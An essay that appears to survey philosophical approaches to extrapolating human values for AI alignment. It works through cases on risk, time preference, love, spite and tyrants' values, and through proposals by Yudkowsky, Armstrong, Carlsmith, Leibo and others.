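After reflection, most people would probably still want earned esteem from people they respect. They seem less likely to still want others to rank below them, except in contests that everyone has chosen to enter. But some people are proud of looking down on their neighbours, and more knowledge wouldn't necessarily change that. A machine serving a whole town couldn't satisfy everyone who wanted to be at the top, but that wouldn't make anyone's wish less genuine.

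### Certainty and delay

Suppose a rescue coordinator can save 50 of 100 trapped miners for certain, or try a riskier method that will save either all of them or none. If the riskier method has a 50 per cent chance of working, both methods save 50 miners on average. If it has a 60 per cent chance, it saves an average of 60, so a coordinator who insists on certainty saves ten fewer on average. She may make the same choice every time, however we word the question, but that doesn't show whether her preference for certainty is a bias or one of her values.

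One way to find out is to have her consider the choice from the miners' point of view. If nobody knows which 50 the safe method would reach, each miner has a 50 per cent chance of surviving with the safe method and a 60 per cent chance with the riskier one. Every miner who cared only about surviving would choose the riskier method. If the coordinator wants only what is best for each of them, her caution is a mistake, and she may well give it up when she sees this.

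She could also imagine facing the same choice 100 times. In total, the safe method would save 5,000 people, and the riskier one would save 6,000 on average. If the rescues were independent, the riskier method would have about a 97 per cent chance of saving more people overall. This is a strong argument for taking the risk as a general policy, though it may not persuade someone who will face the choice only once.

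She might have another reason for choosing certainty. Perhaps the miners are the last speakers of a language, and 50 survivors could keep it alive. Her caution would then serve something she values besides the number of lives. Or perhaps she could never forgive herself for losing 50 people she could certainly have saved. On reflection, she might decide that her own conscience should matter less than the extra chance for the miners.

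She may also still prefer certainty after hearing all these arguments, for no further reason. People who regard risk aversion as a bias expect most of us to give it up if we saw that doing so led to better outcomes. They may be right about most people and still be wrong about her. If she approves of her caution and would refuse to lose it, then it is one of her values by each of the tests of information, endorsement and stability.

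Pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it will happen later, raises a similar problem. It differs from wanting a reward sooner because you might die before a later one arrives, which is often reasonable. Hyperbolic discounters fail the stability test because they change their minds as a reward gets closer. But someone who counts each year as 90 per cent as important as the year before passes the test, because he will never reverse a choice just because time has passed. At 30, he will regard a full day of agony at 80 as no worse than about seven minutes of it now.

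A young man who steeply discounts his future might do so less if he vividly imagined being 80. At 80, he would probably wish that he had cared more about his old age. But the old man has to live with the consequences of his younger self's choices, so he isn't an impartial judge either. Parfit's view of survival would also give the young man some reason to care less about himself at 80.

Parfit also imagined a man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Street's defence of this attitude. On one interpretation she considers, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that Tuesday. His earlier selves would then be working against his Tuesday self, and what he endorses would depend on which day we ask him. Someone who keeps postponing the dentist has a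 milder version of this conflict. If Parfit's man never regretted the operation, even during it, nothing in his own attitudes would show that he had made a mistake.

### Love for one's own and hostility to others

Parental love and hostility to outsiders may have related evolutionary origins, since both could have helped our ancestors protect their relatives. They can still differ on the other criteria. A mother usually knows that her son is no better than other children, so learning more about those children need not weaken her love for him. Hostility to outsiders often rests on a belief that they are dangerous or inferior, and may disappear when that belief does.

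Being partial to one's own town or country can involve either love or hostility. To separate them, we can change only what outsiders get. Suppose a man's town will gain ten jobs whatever happens, and he can decide whether the next town gains twenty or none, with no effect on his own. If he chooses none, he wants the outsiders to do badly. If he gladly chooses twenty, his loyalty is probably concern for his neighbours without hostility to anyone else.

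But a wish that comes from love can fail these tests. A judge at a music competition may want to give her son the prize because she loves him, and be ashamed of wanting it. Her love belongs among her values, but she would probably exclude the wish to cheat for him. Hostility can also pass the tests of information and endorsement, as when a man has no false beliefs about foreigners and is proud of despising them. As with Caligula, though, that gives nobody else a reason to act on his contempt.

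Full information could also weaken love in a way that the mother would reject. If she knew every child in the world as vividly as she knows her son, she might come to care about them all equally, even though she now thinks that loving him more is part of being his mother. She could learn from her informed self that distant children matter more than she had realised, and give more money to help them, without wanting to love her son any less.

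## How the criteria can be combined when they disagree

Two criteria conflict in the case of the mother whose informed self would care about every child equally. She endorses her preference for her own son, but it might not survive full information. Whether the preference belongs among her extrapolated values depends on which criterion should take priority. One approach is to ask how well the preference fits with everything else she values.

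### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

Philosophers usually explain this kind of fit through reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their particular judgements and general principles until the two agree. Nelson Goodman described the method for rules of inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

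John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgements, which she makes calmly and without a personal stake, such as that slavery is unjust. She looks for principles that account for them, and when a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of. Rawls later called the result narrow if she has only made her existing views consistent, and wide if she has also considered rival theories and the arguments for them.

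Suppose Hana believes that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs. She gives away a third of her salary, eats no meat and once turned down a well-paid job because she thought the company did harm. She also spends £3,000 a year on an old horse that she loves but nobody can ride any more. By her principle, the money would do far more good elsewhere. Almost everything else she believes supports the principle, so the smallest change that would make her consistent is to give up the horse.

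Under Goodman's method, she could instead amend the principle to let people spend part of their income on those they love. The amended principle is less simple, but it accounts for more of what she cares about. Which outlook is most coherent depends on whether we count principles, count commitments or consider how much she would mind losing each one.

Hana may also not be inconsistent. Desires that compete for the same money can both be genuine, as when someone wants both a holiday and a new roof, whereas contradictory beliefs can't both be true. Hana contradicts herself only if she also believes she ought to give away everything she can spare. Carlsmith asks why consistency should be able to eliminate other values outright, when it could be one value among many. He adds that if a method would make someone give up something they cherish, they can count this as a reason to doubt the method.

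The same freedom protects worse attitudes, since a man who despises foreigners could keep his contempt and adjust his principles to suit it. Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium only reshuffles people's prejudices. Wide reflective equilibrium partly answers this objection, because the man would have to defend any claims about foreigners that his contempt rests on. Hana's love for her horse, like Elena's for Marco, rests on no such claims, so poor fit counts less against it.

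### Adding preferences up

In reflective equilibrium, the person weighs their own judgements. Stuart Armstrong's *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019) proposes a way for a machine to do the weighing, by combining the person's preferences into a utility function. This function gives every outcome a number, so that the machine can choose the outcome with the highest number. Behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, so Armstrong starts from how they think.

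The basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison a person makes within a mental model of some small part of the world, with everything else left in the background. For example, Hana pictures the horse in its field and the horse sold to a stranger, and prefers the first. Many such comparisons never come up in ordinary life, so the machine would also work out how she would answer brief hypothetical questions. The questions have to be brief because a long argument might change Hana before she answers.

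Each partial preference has a weight that reflects its strength, and the machine extends these preferences to complete outcomes and combines them. Meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences) can raise or lower the weights. Armstrong treats wishes about what kind of person to be separately from wishes about the rest of the world.

A simple rule with invented numbers shows how a meta-preference could work. Harriet can help her co-worker rehearse a presentation or leave them to fail. Out of spite, she gives their failure a weight of 6, and out of kindness, she gives their success a weight of 4. On these weights alone, she should leave them to fail. But she also wishes she felt no spite. The rule multiplies the weight of her spite by 1 − *m*, where *m* is the strength of that wish, from 0 for no objection to 1 for complete rejection. If *m* is 0.5, her spite counts for 3 and she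 should help. The same is true for any *m* above one third.

This rule lets Harriet's disapproval reduce her spite, but not the reverse. It is therefore open to Watson's objection to ranking second-order desires above the rest. But the priority is at least a matter of degree, so a faint wish to be nicer can't cancel a strong desire.

Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than a perfect one, and wants to limit how far it can depart from the person's starting point. Otherwise, a series of small, reasonable revisions might end with values the person would now find repellent. One possible limit is to let meta-preferences remove no more than a tenth of the total weight of someone's preferences. If Harriet's preferences have a total weight of 50, the weight of her spite can fall from 6 to 1, which is enough for her kindness to prevail. If Hana wanted all her values to follow from a single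 principle, and her love for the horse had a weight of 8 out of 50, the limit would leave it with at least 3.

The limit works badly for a man whose feud with his neighbour has a weight of 30 out of 50, and who has wished for years to be free of it. The feud's weight can fall only to 25, so it still outweighs everything else he wants. The limit is meant to keep people from being talked out of what they love, but it also preserves the desires they most want to lose. We could relax the limit when someone has steadily wished for a long time to lose a desire, but Watson's man may have hated his sexual desires for just as long, so the limit would be relaxed for him too.

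### More certainty to act than to refrain

The machine will often be unsure whether a preference should count. In these cases, Yudkowsky's proposal gives warnings more weight than instructions. Spread, muddle and distance all weaken an extrapolated "do this" faster than an extrapolated "don't". The rule also depends on how specific the goal is, since steering people into one narrow kind of future takes more agreement than keeping them out of one.

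Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but we can justify a rule like this by comparing the losses from different mistakes. Suppose a machine that manages Hana's money is deciding whether to sell the horse. If her love for it belongs among her extrapolated values, selling the horse means a loss of 20 for her. If it doesn't, keeping the horse means a loss of 1. If *p* is the probability that her love belongs, selling has an expected loss of 20*p* and keeping has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The machine should keep the horse if *p* is more than 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

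Suppose an extrapolation suggests that Hana would value a life of complete silence, for reasons she can't yet follow. Suppose also that moving her to a silent monastery would leave her 1 unit better off if the extrapolation is right and 20 units worse off if it is wrong. The machine should then move her only if the probability that the extrapolation is right is above 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

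When a preference is doubtful, the machine should therefore be much readier to protect it than to promote it. For example, it shouldn't sell Hana's horse, but it shouldn't buy her a second one either. Similarly, it shouldn't erase Harriet's spite without her agreement, but it shouldn't help her act on it, since that would harm somebody else.

Doing nothing is sometimes the choice that can't be reversed. If the horse will die without an operation tonight, the machine should pay for the operation even if it is only moderately confident that Hana would want it to.

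If Hana herself decides to sell the horse, a 5 per cent chance of regret is a poor reason to forbid the sale, though it may be a good reason to ask her to wait a week.

### Who chooses the idealisation

The probabilities in these examples depend on how we extrapolate Hana's values. Hana may reach a different view if she spends a year reading moral philosophy than if she spends it at the stables. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose an idealisation and finds problems with all of them.

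We could try to choose it without relying on anyone's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because a person who has it has nothing more to learn about the world. But a fully informed Hana would still have to decide between her principle and her horse, and she couldn't settle that by learning more facts. We could also make her calm, imaginative and empathetic, but we would be favouring those traits because we value them. Enoch's watch argument shows that we can't defend these traits as aids to accuracy unless there is an independent truth for her to track.

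A second option is to let Hana's actual attitudes decide, as Yudkowsky does when he asks what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. But those attitudes may also conflict, if some days she wishes she were a saint and on others she thinks saints miss most of what makes life good. Carlsmith compares this approach to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle the matter using the best procedure. It would also mean that Hana could not be wrong about the procedure, though she could be wrong about everything else. Some people would choose to stop learning as soon as their present beliefs felt secure, and we would have to accept that as their idealisation.

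The third option is to use the procedure a person would choose if they were idealised, which is meant to rule out choices they would make only because they are poorly informed. This is circular, because we have to know how to idealise them before we can work out what they would choose. Requiring only that the person would approve of the procedure after going through it is too easy to satisfy, because a skilled brainwasher can make his victims grateful for the brainwashing.

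Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies reviewing every step. He then asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. In practice we would stop when we ran out of time or money, but that isn't a good enough reason to stop when defining someone's values.

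Carlsmith allows that most reasonable procedures might lead to similar results, or that the remaining vagueness might be harmless. But he doubts that idealised values can have the kind of authority over a person that an independent truth would have. Hypothetical selves can inform Hana, but she has to decide how far to trust them, sometimes before she has finished reflecting.

### Letting the present self choose

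A 2022 proposal in the philosophy journal *Synthese* develops this idea. Its main example is a woman called Greenie, who wants good health, close relationships and an interesting life, and cares intensely about the environment. With full information and consistent values, she could become a marine biologist, a conservationist or an investor in green technology. She could also become an eco-terrorist who blows up power stations and finds the work deeply fulfilling. These ideal selves are equally well informed, but the conservationist and the eco-terrorist would be appalled by each other.

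A vote among the ideal selves, as in the parliament described earlier, would probably favour the moderate careers. But Greenie couldn't follow the calculation, and its result might not motivate her. The proposal therefore gives authority to whichever ideal self the actual Greenie would choose if she could survey them all. It compares this self to a trustee who acts in her interests without simply obeying her present wishes.

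Whichever candidate Greenie chooses, she will be taking advice from someone informed and consistent, because all the candidates already are. This is the reply to the objection that she seems a poor judge, since she needed idealising because she was ignorant and inconsistent.

This is convincing for decisions like Nadia's about the family farm, where several lives might suit her equally well. It is less convincing for Fred, because if one informed Fred has lost his hatred and another has kept it, the Fred who hates Steve today may well choose the second. The present self's choice might also be unstable. Ana could choose a non-smoking self at breakfast and a smoking one at a party. By its own terms, the proposal solves the problem only if the actual person would make a definite choice.

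### Whether a ruthless person would turn out kind

How we idealise people matters most when they have power over others. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that even a ruthless ruler's CEV (his extrapolated values) would probably be fairly benign. It attributes much of what such rulers do to the need to stay in power. A leader who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would prefer. Without that need, he would still have friends, people he loved and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. He might want to torture his enemies forever, which would be terrible for them, but this would outweigh the good in the rest of the future only if he also created vast numbers of new people to torture.

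According to the essay, some minds would remain cruel after any amount of reflection, but such minds are rare. In the comments, its author puts the chance of a good outcome for this particular ruler at 90 per cent or more, but admits that some of the supporting arguments are not very strong.

Other commenters think cruelty is often more than a means to power, because some people enjoy terrorising others. One commenter imagines a zealot who first wants sinners to burn in hell because God wills it, and later comes to feel that a just world requires it. The zealot would then still want this after learning that there is no God. A selfish ruler might also not care how many other people flourish, and might keep a small court at his mercy and leave the rest of the universe empty. The author replies that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren, so the universe would eventually fill up. *many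 individual cevs are probably quite bad* (2026) takes the opposite view.

The essay's argument is strongest for instrumental cruelty. A ruler who has people killed only because he fears a coup would have no reason to do it if he were safe. The argument is much weaker for terminal cruelty, and nobody has observed how a tyrant behaves when he has full information and nothing to fear. Our intuitions are also unreliable here. The essay points out that people exaggerate the wickedness of their enemies, but the true-self experiments suggest that people also expect to find goodness deep down in everyone.

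The answer also depends on how we idealise the person. Suppose a ruler admires hardness and is ashamed of the pity he sometimes feels. If we make him more like the person he wishes he were, he will lose the pity. A commenter on *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* suggests that people who want to alter their own minds could try the change for a while, return to their earlier state, and decide from a record of the trial whether to make it permanent. This safeguard might save an altruist from a change she would regret, but a ruthless man who read the record of his kinder self might only think him weak.

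### Requirements, flourishing and reasons

One response to these doubts is to fix some of a machine's conduct in advance, as the floor in *Position* does. The machine's objective is competence, but it can't trade away accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for a better result. If it can't help within these constraints, it declines. Above the floor, it adapts to people's different values, such as how much they expect families to support elderly parents.

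Critics may say the floor reflects one culture's values. *Position* answers that each requirement has a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. For example, we can check accuracy against the facts, and honesty against what the machine itself represents as true. This shows that we can measure the requirements, but not that everyone should rank honesty above kindness. *Position* concedes that its choice of standards belongs to a tradition. It also accepts a practical compromise on honesty, under which a machine may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial.

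The floor protects the evidence for a person's values, though it doesn't identify them. Hana's endorsement is weak evidence of her values if a machine has flattered or misled her into it.

*Positive Alignment* proposes that AI should support human flourishing, without assuming that flourishing takes one form or has a final state. What helps a child flourish may not help an adult, and people's values change with their circumstances. A machine would therefore keep adjusting to Hana as she changed, instead of calculating what values she would end up with. She would also decide what it should help her with. If she asked it to hold her to her long-term goals, it could resist her impulses, but it shouldn't impose goals that somebody else had chosen.

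This avoids having to predict a fully informed Hana, but the machine still has to recognise progress. *Positive Alignment* suggests that one sign of progress is a shift from impulsive desires to reflective ones. By that measure, Watson's man would be flourishing more as he suppressed his sexual desires. Letting users choose the goals also brings back the problem with relying on actual attitudes, since some users will choose badly.

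A third approach is to record people's reasons as well as their preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* calls for richer models of value that can distinguish lasting values from passing wants. An earlier experiment by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), shows how this might work. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as a request for advice about abortion, and identified from their answers what each person thought was worth paying attention to. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one of these values to another had become wiser, and the researchers combined the judgements into a map. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well.

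An interview like this might help Hana. She might say that she keeps the horse because it depends on her and she won't abandon it, and that she gives to charity for much the same reason. Her two commitments would then fit together better than they seemed to. But people can give sincere reasons for views they don't hold, as many did in the Swedish experiment that secretly reversed their stated moral opinions. A map of what most participants consider wiser also reflects the participants' values, which may differ from Hana's.

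### Living with the conflict

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that looking for hidden values is a mistake. Leibo and colleagues object that CEV treats humanity's moral disagreements as the result of misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that people's better selves would reject. They think that societies contain deep disagreements no argument will remove, and that societies hold together because courts, customs and shared ideas of appropriate behaviour keep conflicts under control. They would therefore have designers ask how people can live together instead of searching for a goal that everyone secretly shares.

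The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people don't experience their morality as a universal core with local customs added. Breaking a rule that only one's own culture recognises can feel just as wrong as breaking one that every culture shares. If so, the values everyone shares may be too few to give a machine much guidance.

This criticism is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, whose machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and would otherwise leave their options open. But if those wishes seldom agreed, the machine would rarely act, and people would still need ways to settle their disputes.

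Leibo and colleagues write about societies, but a similar approach could work for one person. Hana could set aside £3,000 a year for the horse and give away whatever else she can spare, without deciding which commitment is deeper. Many people manage conflicting wants this way, and a machine would not help her by forcing a resolution.

A compromise between two desires doesn't correct any mistakes they rest on, though. If the stable had sold Hana's horse last spring and kept taking her money, her budget would still look like a fair compromise, even though she would certainly want to know about the sale.
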